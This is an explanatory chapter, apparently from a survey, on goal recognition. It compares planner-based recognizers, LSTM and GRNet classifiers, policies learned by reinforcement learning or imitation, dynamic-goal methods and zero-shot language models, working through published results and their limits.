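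Testing a network on plans from many planners cannot replace testing it on people. If the network was trained on generated plans, researchers could ask a few dozen volunteers to solve the same problems and test it on their solutions. If it was trained on people's behavior, researchers should hold out all the data from some people, as Min and colleagues did with the pupils who played Crystal Island, rather than a random selection of sequences. Otherwise the network may score well by recognizing individuals from the training data.

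If the records are dated, researchers can test for change over time by training on those from before a certain day and testing on the later ones. In the building, if they split the records at the day the door opened, the network's accuracy on walks that begin with those four steps would fall from 70% to 10%.

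## Combining a planner with a trained network

A planner relies on a map and a trained network relies on records of past behaviour, so a recognizer that uses both might be able to make up for errors in one with the other. Duhamel and colleagues tried this in 2020 with a planner and an LSTM. After every step, the planner calculates the remaining cost to each goal. The LSTM receives the changes in these costs and learns from recorded walks how much weight to give each change.

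### Turning costs into a sequence

Let c(sₜ, g) be the cost of the cheapest route to goal g from the agent's position after step t. The feature for that step and goal is

c(sₜ₋₁, g) − c(sₜ, g)

It is positive if the step brought the agent closer to g. Duhamel and colleagues call the full set of these differences *gradients of costs*. They also propose *sequential deviations*, which need no planner because they replace the route cost with the straight-line distance h:

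h(sₜ₋₁, g) − h(sₜ, g)

The four steps from S to n in the building with two exits show how the features differ. Suppose exit A is at (6, −4) and exit B is at (−5, 3). Exit B is behind a wall that has a locked door next to S, and the walker gets around the end of the wall at n.

| Feature | Exit | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route cost, correct map | A | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +2 |
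| Route cost, correct map | B | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +4 |
| Route cost, door wrongly open | A | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +2 |
| Route cost, door wrongly open | B | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −2 |
| Straight line | A | +0.8 | +0.7 | +0.7 | −0.8 | +1.4 |
| Straight line | B | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 | +0.3 | −2.4 |

The differences in route cost sum to c(s₀, g) − c(sₜ, g), because the costs at every position between the first and last cancel out. This sum is Masters and Sardina's Δ with the opposite sign. Their shortcut therefore uses only the last column, while the LSTM also receives the order in which the changes occurred.

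The order of the steps can change which goal ranks first. On the wrong map, the sums favour A by +2 to −2. If each step instead counted half as much as the one after it, A would score −0.125 and B +0.125, so B would rank first even with the wrong map. Changing β could never reverse the ranking. But the same weights would mislead the recognizer about somebody who was heading for A and stepped aside to let another person pass. The right weights depend on how people walk, which is why Duhamel and colleagues learn them from examples. An LSTM can also learn patterns that no fixed set of weights captures, for example that three steps away from B followed by one step towards it usually lead to B.

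The straight-line features resemble those from the wrong map because a straight line passes through walls. A network trained in this building could learn that people heading for B start by moving away from it, but one trained elsewhere would have no information about the wall.

### Pedestrians on a street

Duhamel and colleagues first tested the features on 489 walks recorded in a video of a crowded street, using 391 for training and 98 for testing. The five possible goals were a store and four places where people left the scene. The planner's map was drawn from the video and may have had obstacles in the wrong places. 64-unit LSTM encoders processed the features, and a softmax layer gave each goal a probability. A plain LSTM received only the coordinates.

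Both feature types beat both the plain LSTM and Masters and Sardina's method. With 98 test walks, an accuracy of 70% could be off by about nine points in either direction, so small differences between methods mean little. The results for complete walks are also less informative than those for truncated ones, because the researchers assigned each person's goal from the last position on camera, which the complete walk includes.

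The planner may account for little of the improvement. The straight-line features, which use neither a planner nor a map, also beat the plain LSTM. The improvement seems to come from describing each step by its direction relative to the goals. The plain LSTM had to learn the goals' locations, and which movements led to them, from 391 walks. With more walks, it might have done as well.

### Maps the network has never received

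Features that describe movement relative to a goal should also be useful in a new place. Duhamel and colleagues tested this on 30 StarCraft maps, shrunk to three sizes, with five random goals each. They trained the networks on some combinations of obstacles, start and goals, and tested them on others.

For the cost features, they built a larger network that received a sequence of pictures showing the obstacles, open squares, agent and each of the five goals, along with a map of the cost changes. Convolutional layers processed the pictures, and a convolutional LSTM, which applies small filters instead of full weight matrices, combined them over time. The straight-line features went into the same small network as in the street test.

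On maps of 16 by 16 squares, the cost features did best, followed by Masters and Sardina's method and then the straight-line features. At 64 by 64, the network with cost features no longer did well, and the straight-line features came first. At 128 by 128, the researchers didn't have enough computing power to train the larger network, and the straight-line features again beat Masters and Sardina's method.

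The larger network needed a lot of training even on small maps. According to the published settings, it trained on about 819,000 generated examples at 16 by 16 and 4.1 million at 64 by 64. Each 64 by 64 picture has 16 times as many squares, and the walks are longer. The straight-line network receives one number per goal at each step, whatever the size of the map. Duhamel and colleagues suggest that it improves on large maps because longer walks reveal more about the agent's general direction. On small maps, routes to different goals often overlap, and straight-line distances don't account for detours around walls.

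The grid tests didn't include the plain LSTM. They also didn't include a network that received the pictures without the cost changes, so the win at 16 by 16 doesn't show how much the planner's costs contributed, since the pictures alone might have been enough.

### When the costs are wrong

On the 16 by 16 maps, Duhamel and colleagues also corrupted the costs of moving between adjacent squares by adding a random amount between 0 and 10. Each cost had a 20% chance of being changed in one test and a 100% chance in another. They report that both of their networks handled these conditions better than Masters and Sardina's method.

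The straight-line network uses no costs, so its input had not changed. The comparison therefore shows only that the other method got worse, not that this network tolerates the change.

The network with cost features received wrong costs but correct pictures of the obstacles. It could have ignored the costs and relied on the pictures, which Masters and Sardina's method doesn't have. Duhamel and colleagues don't say whether the training maps contained the same errors. If they did, the result shows that a network trained on bad costs learns to discount them. If the training costs were correct, the result is more impressive, because the network tolerated errors it hadn't seen in training.

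The errors were also random. A network can learn to give less weight to costs that are often wrong, but this is different from learning that a particular door is locked. The test supports the claim that a network with a second source of information can tolerate noisy costs. It doesn't show that the network would recover from a consistent mistake in the map, as in the building, without training on walks from that building.

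### Adapting a network with a few examples

The same researchers also tried to transfer a network to new maps without using plan costs. In *A Transfer Learning Method for Goal Recognition Exploiting Cross-Domain Spatial Features*, Duhamel, Maynard and Kabanza (2020) drew each walk as a trail on a 512-by-512-pixel image. The trail replaces the sequence, so they used a convolutional network without an LSTM. They trained it on 16,000 examples from one map with ten goals, then froze its early layers and retrained the rest on a new map.

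Each *shot* of new training data contains an example for every goal at each of four truncation levels, or 40 pictures. With four or five shots, the network was almost as accurate on the new map as one trained there from scratch. With ten shots, it overfit slightly. Freezing some layers helped because the 200 pictures in five shots are too few to retrain the whole network, but with nearly all layers frozen, the network could not adapt enough.

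Without retraining, the network did no better than guessing on a new map. This was unavoidable, because the picture marked all ten goals in the same way, so nothing in the input indicated which goal belonged to which of the network's ten outputs. The grid network with cost features had a separate picture layer for each goal, so it didn't need new examples to make that connection. The failure without retraining therefore doesn't show that what the network had learned about walking was useless on other maps.

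### Filling in gaps for a symbolic recognizer

A network can also improve the observations that a symbolic recognizer then uses to choose the goal. *Using Self-Attention LSTMs to Enhance Observations in Goal Recognition* (2020) takes this approach, and Amado (2022) describes it in more detail in *Combining Learning and Symbolic Planning for Robust Goal and Plan Recognition*.

The observations are states with gaps between them. A program uses the domain model to check whether a single action can lead from each observed state to the next. If not, at least one state is missing. An LSTM with 1,024 units and an attention layer then ranks the states that might come next. The program checks the top ten in order and takes the first that an action can reach, repeating this process until the gap closes or no valid prediction remains. It then passes the completed sequence to Pereira and colleagues'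 landmark recognizer.

Amado trained one LSTM per domain on 80 plans, cut into roughly 1,000 to 5,000 shorter sequences, and tested on 20 other plans. With half of the states observed, the landmark recognizer's results changed as follows, where precision is the share of returned goals that are correct.

| Domain | Accuracy | Precision | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 40% → 80% | 35% → 70% | 1.15 → 1.15 |
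| Logistics | 20% → 80% | 20% → 40% | 1.00 → 2.00 |
| Sliding-tile puzzle | 95% → 100% | 43% → 44% | 2.20 → 2.25 |
| Lights Out | 60% → 80% | 46% → 44% | 1.30 → 1.80 |

The 2020 paper reports an average improvement of 60%, which must be a relative gain. Across all four domains and three levels of observation in the thesis, average accuracy rises from 52% to 81%, a gain of 29 percentage points, or 56% in relative terms. Some of this gain comes from returning more goals. In Blocksworld the recognizer improved without doing so, but in Lights Out higher accuracy came with slightly lower precision. Each figure is based on 20 problems, so a single problem changes accuracy by five percentage points.

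The completed sequences don't always match what the agent did. In Blocksworld they average 16.8 states when half of the plan is observed, although the complete plans have about 14. The LSTM can also continue beyond the last observation, and the program stops it when the sequence reaches a candidate goal. In such cases the network's output has in effect determined the goal before the landmark recognizer begins. A comparison with an LSTM trained on the same 80 plans to predict goals directly would have shown how much the symbolic part contributes.

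*Robust Neuro-Symbolic Goal and Plan Recognition* (Amado, Fraga Pereira and Meneguzzi, 2023) makes more use of the candidate goals by completing the observations separately for each one. At every gap, the program eliminates the next states that differ too much from the LSTM's prediction. It then uses a planning heuristic, which quickly estimates how far one state is from another, to pick the state with the lowest average distance to the next observation and the candidate goal. The program can skip an observation it can't fit in, which allows for sensor errors. It prefers the goal whose completed sequence contains the most observations, and breaks ties in favour of the shortest sequence. Amado and colleagues report that the combination did better than the domain model or the network alone when observations were both few and noisy.

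### Learning the domain model from pictures

All these methods except the trail pictures and the straight-line features need somebody to supply a map or a domain model. Amado's thesis also describes how to learn a domain model from pictures of puzzles and give it to a symbolic recognizer. The autoencoder described earlier turns each picture into 36 bits. A program then compares the bits before and after each move and treats those that changed as the effects of an action. It groups moves with the same effects, and any bit that has the same value before every move in a group becomes a precondition.

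Suppose there are only four bits, and the program receives the moves 0110 → 1110 and 0100 → 1100. Both change the first bit from 0 to 1, so they form one action. Before both moves, the first bit was 0, the second 1 and the fourth 0, so the learned action requires these values. The third bit varied, so it doesn't matter. If the puzzle also allows 0010 → 1010 but the program never receives that example, the learned model wrongly requires the second bit to be 1. To avoid such mistakes, Amado needed every possible move in each puzzle, which meant 967,680 examples for the sliding tiles.

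Even with nearly perfect coverage, the learned models were cumbersome and left more candidate goals than hand-coded models did. For sliding tiles with handwritten digits, the program produced 4,946 actions, compared with 192 in a hand-coded model. With half of the sequence observed, Ramírez and Geffner's method returned an average of 1.3 of the six candidate goals using the hand-coded model, and between 2.8 and 4.8 using the learned models, depending on the pictures. On the Tower of Hanoi, even with the complete sequence, it returned all four candidates using the learned model, compared with 1.3 using the hand-coded one.

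On Lights Out, by contrast, the method returned on average 5.4 of six candidates with the handwritten model and 5.1 or 5.6 with the learned ones. The learned model therefore doesn't explain the poor symbolic results on this puzzle, which made the LSTM of Amado and colleagues look so strong in 2018. The plans were so short that half of one contained fewer than three observations.

### Averaging the two answers

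The simplest way to combine a planner with a learned model is to have each produce a probability distribution over goals and then average the two. Wilken, Cohausz and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Combination of Planning-Based and Data-Driven Methods for Goal Recognition*, give an example of how the two might complement each other. Somebody in a flat drinks two beers and then walks to the toilet. Drinking beer isn't a precondition for using the toilet, so it doesn't affect the ranking of plan costs. In their test, the planner-based method ranked the toilet above the shower only at the fifth of the last six steps, whether or not the observations included the beer. With records of past behaviour, a learned model would make the connection much sooner.

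Wilken and colleagues tested the idea on recordings of people cooking one of five recipes, which took an average of 58 to 111 actions depending on the recipe. Their learned model is naive Bayes, which counts how often each fact (for example, that the person is holding a cucumber) is true for each goal and multiplies the resulting probabilities as if the facts were independent. It has few parameters and can learn from a handful of recordings. With the training data available, an LSTM never exceeded 25% accuracy, compared with about 20% for guessing among the five recipes.

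Naive Bayes was more accurate during the first 10% to 20% of the actions, and the planner was more accurate after that. The weight given to Naive Bayes therefore falls as more actions are observed. With five training recordings, it starts at 0.48, drops to 0.25 after about 22 actions and is below 0.01 after 50. With more recordings, it stays high for longer. The weighted average was at least about as accurate as either method throughout the sequence, and clearly more accurate than both at some points between 3% and 30% of the way through. The advantage was largest with three to seven training recordings.

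Wilken and colleagues searched for the settings that gave the best weights but don't describe separate data for this search, so the advantage may be somewhat inflated. The result still matters because the actions came from real people, who had not followed the efficient recipe a planner would compute.

### Using the planner only when necessary

Averaging requires running the planner every time. In *Fast and Slow Goal Recognition*, Chiari and colleagues run GRNet first and call a planner only if GRNet's answer fails one of two checks.

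For the first check, *confidence*, the program averages GRNet's fact scores for each candidate goal. The gap between the best two averages must exceed 0.08 divided by the number of facts in the top goal. For the second, *experience*, the program takes the facts in the top goal that GRNet scores above 0.5 and looks up how often such predictions were right on held-out data. These rates must average above 80%.

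If both checks succeed, the program returns GRNet's answer. If only the confidence check fails, the planner compares just the nearly tied goals. If the experience check fails, the planner compares all the candidates. The planner applies Ramírez and Geffner's 2009 test for optimal plans. If it finds no answer in time, the program still returns GRNet's answer.

The confidence check is easy to satisfy. In the earlier example with blocks C, B and F, GRNet gave "C on B" a score of 1.000 and "F on C" only 0.017. The average scores for the two candidate goals were 0.509 and 0.002, a gap of 0.507, which is well above the threshold of 0.04 for a goal with two facts. The experience check also excludes "F on C" because its score is below 0.5. If GRNet's predictions of "C on B" are usually correct, the planner doesn't run, even though GRNet has missed half of the goal.

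The table shows the results with half of the actions observed, after GRNet had trained on 24,000 plans. The planner had up to 30 minutes for each planning problem, and each recognition problem involves many planning problems. Tied goals receive partial credit.

| Domain | GRNet accuracy | Planner accuracy | Combined accuracy | Planner time | Combined time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 62.9% | 79.6% | 77.8% | 183 min | 42 min |
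| Depots | 77.1% | 94.2% | 92.3% | 72 min | 3 min |
| Logistics | 71.2% | 66.5% | 78.7% | 174 min | 50 min |
| Zenotravel | 87.3% | 97.2% | 93.4% | 93 min | 1 min |

In three domains, the combination is two to four points less accurate than the planner but saves most of the planner's running time. In Logistics, it outperforms both the planner and GRNet alone, because the planner often runs out of time and GRNet can still answer. An average of 42 or 50 minutes is still far too slow for following somebody through a building.

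A partly trained network was the greatest risk to accuracy in Depots. After training on 6,000 plans, GRNet performed so poorly that the program always called the planner, and combined accuracy stayed at 94.2%. After 12,000 plans, GRNet passed the checks often enough to lower combined accuracy to 87.8%. At this stage, raising the experience threshold from 80% to 90% increased combined accuracy, averaged over all levels of observation, from 86.3% to 90.0%, but the average time rose from 43 to 62 minutes.

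The system can also learn while in use. Whenever the planner runs, the system stores the resulting plans and their goals. After every 960 new plans, it retrains GRNet, mixing in older plans so that the network doesn't lose what it learned from them. Over time, the system should need the planner less often.

This works in the experiments because the agents always follow optimal plans and the domain model is correct. A person who wastes one step can fail the planner's test for the true goal. If the model wrongly shows the door to exit B as open, the planner will produce plans that go through it, and GRNet will learn from them. The experience check won't detect the mistake if the held-back plans come from the same model. The network and the planner would then both give the wrong exit, which would make the answer look more reliable than it is.

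## Learning a policy for each goal, and asking a language model

GRNet and the LSTMs for Crystal Island learn to map a sequence of observations to a goal. A recognizer can instead learn how an agent typically acts when pursuing each goal, then choose the goal whose behaviour best matches the observations. Planner-based recognizers make the same kind of comparison, but they generate the behaviour with a planner instead of learning it from practice or demonstrations.

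A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. In *Goal Recognition as Reinforcement Learning*, Amado, Mirsky and Meneguzzi (2022) learn a policy for each candidate goal by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from the rewards that follow. For each goal g, the program trains in a simulator that gives a reward of 100 for reaching g and nothing otherwise. It learns a table of values Q_g(s, a), which estimate the reward to expect from taking action a in state s and then heading for g. Each step of delay cuts a reward's value by a tenth, so once learning is complete, an action that leaves k more steps to the goal has a value of 100 × 0.9ᵏ.

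### Scoring three steps

The simplest scoring rule adds up the values of the observed actions and picks the goal with the highest total:

score(g) = Σ Q_g(sₜ, aₜ), where the sum runs over the observed steps t

Suppose a person stands four steps from each of two exits, A and B. Their first two steps lead towards both exits, and the third leads towards A but away from B.

| Step | Steps left to A | Value for A | Steps left to B | Value for B |
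|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 72.9 | 3 | 72.9 |
| 2 | 2 | 81.0 | 2 | 81.0 |
| 3 | 1 | 90.0 | 3 | 72.9 |
| Total | | 243.9 | | 226.8 |

The recognizer chooses A. However, the rule favours nearby goals. Suppose the person is in a corridor, with exit A ten steps to the east and exit C one step to the west, and takes three steps east. A gets only 38.7 + 43.0 + 47.8, or about 130, because it is still far away. C gets 81.0 + 72.9 + 65.6, or about 220, although every step led away from it. Amado and colleagues chose candidate goals that lie close together, so their tests were unlikely to reveal this.

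Their other two rules first turn the values into a policy by dividing each action's value by the total for all actions available in that state. This removes the effect of distance. If the person in the corridor can only go east or west, the policy for A gives each step east a probability of 55%, and the policy for C gives it 45%. Multiplying these over the three steps and applying Bayes' rule with equal priors would give A a probability of 65%. Amado and colleagues don't multiply the probabilities. One of their rules measures the divergence between the policy and the observed actions, but the printed formula can't be quite what they used, because it would rank a policy that gives every observed action 40% above one that gives them all 100%.

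They tested the method on Blocksworld, the Tower of Hanoi and a grid, with ten problems per domain and four candidate goals in each. The table compares the divergence rule with Ramírez and Geffner's 2010 method, averaged over five levels of observation from 10% to 100%. Returning extra wrong goals lowers precision but not recall.

| Domain | Precision, learned policies | Precision, planner | Recall, learned policies | Recall, planner |
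|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Tower of Hanoi | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Grid | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.98 |

The planner-based method missed the true goal less often in two domains, but it returned many more wrong goals, mainly because of ties. The best scoring rule depended on the agent. In Blocksworld, when the agent made two wrong moves and had to correct them, and half of its actions were missing, the divergence rule's precision fell from 1.00 to 0.33, while the simple sum still reached 0.95.

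Rough policies were enough for these results. The program trained for 500 episodes per goal, and training for 30,000 episodes instead changed the length of its plans by only about 5%.

This approach needs a simulator to practise in, but no planner and no examples of anyone's behaviour. In these tests, a program built the simulators from ordinary PDDL domain models. If a simulator of the building with the locked door wrongly showed that door as open, the policy learned for goal B would go through it. The recognizer would then make the same mistake as a planner with the wrong map.

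### Learning the policies from demonstrations

GRAIL, which Elhadad and colleagues presented in 2026, learns its policies by imitating recorded behaviour. The simplest version uses *behavioural cloning*, a form of supervised learning in which the input is a state and the label is the action the agent took there. Two other versions, GAIL and AIRL, train each policy against a second network that learns to distinguish its behaviour from the demonstrations. These two also need a simulator during training. To score a goal, GRAIL compares each observed action aₜ with the action that the goal's policy would choose:

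score(g) = −(1/T) Σ ‖π_g(sₜ) − aₜ‖²

The goal with the smallest average squared error wins. The scores are not probabilities, and Elhadad and colleagues leave calibrated ones to future work.

The researchers used a nine-by-nine grid with up to six goals and a simulated robot arm with four. Some agents took the best route. Others were noisy. In the grid, these agents turned left and right before each action, and on the arm the researchers added random errors to the movements. A third group always preferred one of several equally short routes, as in the experiment described earlier. The table shows the F-measure for the first two groups in the grid with six goals. GRAQL is Amado and colleagues' method.

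| Agent | Observed | GRAQL | Cloning | GAIL | AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 10% | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Optimal | 30% | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Noisy | 10% | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Noisy | 30% | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.77 |

With optimal agents, the differences between GRAQL and the best version of GRAIL were small, and the 95% intervals over ten runs overlapped. GRAQL was slightly ahead when there were only two goals. Imitation helped more with noisy agents, as one would expect, because GRAIL was trained on seven demonstrations per goal from agents with the same habit of turning, while GRAQL learned without demonstrations. So the result shows the value of having records of the agent at least as much as the value of a particular method.

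On the robot arm, GRAIL received only the first 2% of each movement. When the movements were noisy, it beat DRACO, a recognizer that learns neural-network policies by reinforcement learning, by up to about 0.4. For movements without noise, the paper's introduction describes GRAIL as equal to reinforcement learning or slightly worse, but its results section has every version of GRAIL ahead of DRACO.

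Behavioural cloning took about 5 seconds of training per goal in the grid, compared with 300 for GRAQL. But GRAIL needs demonstrations whose goals are known, which is the same kind of data an LSTM classifier needs. Elhadad and colleagues didn't compare GRAIL with a classifier, and it is unclear how well one would do with seven sequences per goal. The closest comparison is Anschel and Keren's test on recorded traffic, in which a method that learned how agents move towards each goal gave better probabilities than a GRU classifier.

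### Why a new goal needs only one new policy

Suppose 100 people leave a building by exit A and 100 by exit B, and that 30 of those going to A and 70 of those going to B begin with the same four steps. After those steps, a classifier should give B a probability of 0.70. The owner then opens exit C, which another 100 people use, and 50 of them begin with the same steps. The correct probability for B falls to 70/150, or 0.47, and A's falls from 0.30 to 0.20. Both of the classifier's outputs are now wrong, so it needs retraining on a mixture of old and new records.

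A recognizer with one policy per goal instead stores how people behave *given* their goal. The share of people who begin with these steps is still 0.70 among those going to B and 0.30 among those going to A. The recognizer only has to learn the share for C, 0.50, and Bayes' rule then gives B 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.30 + 0.50), or 0.47 again. This works as long as the people who still go to A and B walk as they did before.

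GRNet avoids the problem in another way, because it can score any goal made up of facts it has outputs for. Outside planning domains, a list of such facts is often unavailable.

Training another policy can still take too long for some uses, such as a kitchen robot that needs a new one whenever somebody adds a recipe. Shamir and Mirsky report that DRACO needed ten hours to learn its policies in a simulated car park with five candidate goals.

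### When the list of goals keeps changing

*ODGR* (Shamir, Elhadad and colleagues, 2024) named this problem *online dynamic goal recognition*. The recognizer first learns about an environment, then receives a list of candidate goals and observes agents pursuing them. Later lists replace earlier ones. Their solution learns Q-values for a few goals in advance and combines them when a new goal arrives, but they tested it only on simple maps without obstacles.

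*General Dynamic Goal Recognition*, from May 2025, proposes a single policy that takes the goal as an extra input. In a maze with four rooms, this shared policy needed about 2 million training steps to learn to reach randomly placed goals. A separate policy for one goal needed 200,000 to 300,000 steps in one run, but in another it had not succeeded after 2 million. Going by the faster run, training the shared policy takes as many steps as training seven to ten separate ones, and it then needs no more training for further goals. However, these figures are about reaching goals, and a policy that does this well isn't necessarily good for recognizing which goal another agent is heading for.

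Shamir and Mirsky's GRAML, also from May 2025, uses an LSTM that compares sequences. In training, the LSTM turns each of two sequences into a list of numbers, v and w, and the similarity between them is

similarity = exp(−Σ |vᵢ − wᵢ|)

The label is 1 if the sequences lead to the same goal and 0 otherwise, and the loss is cross-entropy. Suppose an observed walk becomes (0.2, 0.9), an example walk to exit A becomes (0.3, 0.7) and one to exit B becomes (0.9, 0.1). The distances are 0.3 and 1.5, so the similarities are 0.74 and 0.22, and the recognizer chooses A. Adding exit C requires one example walk to C but no change to the LSTM. If no example is available, a planner or a shared policy can generate one. With a shared policy, this took 36 seconds in the car park.

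*Online Dynamic Goal Recognition in Gym Environments* (Shamir, Elhadad and colleagues, September 2025) presents a common set of tests for these methods. The table shows the recognizers' accuracy in percent when they received the first half of each sequence. The LSTM in the last column received its example sequences from an outside source.

| Environment | One policy per goal (DRACO) | One shared policy | LSTM comparing sequences |
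|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | 86 | 84 | 95 |
| Car park | 95 | 54 | 88 |
| Maze with four rooms | 79 | 22 | 80 |
| Maze with an obstacle | 81 | 26 | 42 |

The LSTM adapts to new goals with little or no loss of accuracy in two environments, but in the maze with an obstacle it is about half as accurate as DRACO. Agents in that maze can reach many goals by going round either side of the obstacle, so an example that goes one way may look quite unlike a walk to the same goal that goes the other way.

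The shared policy's results are suspicious because its accuracy in the car park and both mazes is exactly the same whether it receives 30% of the sequence or all of it. Its answers apparently didn't depend on the observations. The policy can't have been useless, since the LSTM reached 74% in the maze with four rooms when it used examples generated by a shared policy. The fault may lie in how the program compares observations with the policy.

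In *General Dynamic Goal Recognition using Goal-Conditioned and Meta Reinforcement Learning*, Elhadad, Morrissey and Mirsky (2026) add two fallbacks for goals that the shared policy handles badly. The program can train the policy briefly on the new goal, or retrieve a policy it stored when the same goal came up before. Another version, for new environments, starts from a policy trained on many layouts and adjusts it to the current one. In all of this work, the list of goals changes between tasks, and the agent is assumed to keep a single goal while the recognizer watches.

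### Giving the problem to a language model

A large language model needs neither a simulator nor demonstrations. In May 2026, Gusmão and colleagues tested four models on standard planning benchmarks without training them for the task. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, and two small models with public weights, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5-9B. The domains were Blocksworld, Driverlog, dock-worker robots and Campus, an easy domain with two candidate goals.

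The prompt contained the full domain model in PDDL, the objects and start state, the candidate goals and the observed actions. The language model had to score every goal, with the scores adding up to one, then list the goals tied for first place and explain the choice. A planner-based recognizer needs almost exactly the same inputs, so somebody still has to write the domain model even though the language model replaces the planner.

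The table shows the percentage of problems in which the returned goals included the true one.

| Actions observed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark recognizer | 44.8 | 59.4 | 69.0 | 87.4 | 98.8 |
| GPT-OSS | 67.3 | 68.5 | 76.7 | 85.6 | 96.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3 | 37.1 | 45.5 | 55.0 | 78.5 |
| GPT-4o | 44.3 | 31.9 | 36.4 | 37.5 | 44.8 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 3.0 | 7.0 | 6.8 | 21.2 | 24.5 |

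GPT-OSS leads when 10% of the actions are visible, but it also returns many wrong goals, and the landmark recognizer is more precise. The landmark recognizer is still more precise at 50% (63.7% to 54.3%), but GPT-OSS is slightly more precise when every action is visible (94.2% to 89.1%).

Qwen's figures are low mostly because it failed to produce an answer. It often returned nothing, and one of its complete answers was "You put x on table."

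### Evidence or general knowledge?

Gusmão and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o relies on general knowledge about the domain and fails to integrate new evidence, because its accuracy is the same with 10% of the observations as with 100%. But its precision rose from 16.4% to 32.1% as it received more actions, so the observations did affect its answers, though far less than they should have. GPT-5.4's precision rose from 14.9% to 66.3%, and GPT-OSS clearly used the observations.

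There is also little sign that general knowledge helped much at the start. Picking a goal at random would give a precision of roughly 10% on these problems, so GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 were not far above chance after seeing a tenth of the actions. General knowledge seems unlikely to reveal which lettered blocks an agent wants to stack. Two further tests would help settle the question. Researchers could give the models the same prompt without any observations, which would show how much they can guess from the list of goals alone. They could also replace the names of actions and objects with meaningless words, which Gusmão and colleagues suggest as a next step.

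Some of the errors come from the prompt, which leaves out the fact that actions may be missing. In one problem, Qwen wrote that the sequence was impossible because the hand can't pick up C while it is holding E, and gave no answer. GPT-OSS once gave all 21 goals the same score for a similar reason. GPT-5.4 did better in a problem where the visible actions were lifting A off C, picking up P and stacking P on A. It noted the inconsistency but still chose the only goal with P on A.

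GPT-OSS also produced far more text, about 7,000 to 11,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per problem, compared with about 1,200 for GPT-5.4 and 900 for GPT-4o. Listing some twenty goals with their scores and a short explanation takes up most of 1,200 tokens, so GPT-5.4 probably did little reasoning before answering. This may explain why a small model beat a much larger one. Asking for the explanation before the scores, or allowing more reasoning, could change the ranking. GPT-5.4 was OpenAI's most advanced model at the time of the tests, but stronger models have appeared since, and the table is a poor guide to what those can do.

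### Choosing between the approaches

The approaches differ most in what somebody has to supply:

| Recognizer | Examples with known goals | Model or simulator | To add a goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner or landmarks | none | domain model | add it to the list |
| LSTM classifier | many for every goal | none | collect examples and retrain |
| Policies learned by practice | none | simulator | practise for that goal |
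| Policies learned by cloning | a few for every goal | none | train one more policy |
| LSTM comparing sequences | many for some goals, then one for each new goal | simulator, to generate training data | supply one example |
| Language model | none | domain model in the prompt | add it to the list |

Gusmão and colleagues did not test a trained network, but their results can be compared indirectly with those Chiari and colleagues report for GRNet, because both studies used the landmark recognizer as a baseline. Both also include Blocksworld and Driverlog and give partial credit for ties. The table shows how many percentage points each system scored above or below the landmark recognizer.

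| Domain and share observed | GPT-OSS | GRNet |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 30% | −18.5 | +13.5 |
| Blocksworld, 50% | −15.2 | +18.1 |
| Blocksworld, 70% | −15.1 | +12.6 |
| Driverlog, 30% | −3.6 | +24.1 |
| Driverlog, 50% | +8.2 | +19.3 |
| Driverlog, 70% | +6.5 | +9.9 |

GRNet does better in every row. The two studies used different sets of problems and may have used different landmark scores, so gaps of a few points aren't meaningful, but the gaps in Blocksworld are much larger, at around 30 points. GRNet had also trained on each domain, while GPT-OSS had no special training for either.

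GRNet and CLERNet are also faster than the language models. They take less than a tenth of a second per problem, while GPT-4o took about 10 seconds, GPT-5.4 about 16, and GPT-OSS about two minutes on an old graphics card. The two commercial models cost one or two cents per problem. At that price, a guard's system that updates its prediction every second for one visitor would cost at least 36 dollars an hour, and each answer would arrive ten seconds late.

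A small recurrent network therefore remains a reasonable choice when there are thousands of sequences with known goals, the goals stay the same, and answers are needed within milliseconds. A video game with a fixed set of quests and logs from many players meets all three conditions. With only a handful of recordings per goal, cloned policies look more promising, although they have not yet been compared with an LSTM trained on the same recordings. If the goals change every day and a domain model exists, a landmark recognizer is the safer option, and a language model is worth trying where a delay of a few seconds is acceptable.
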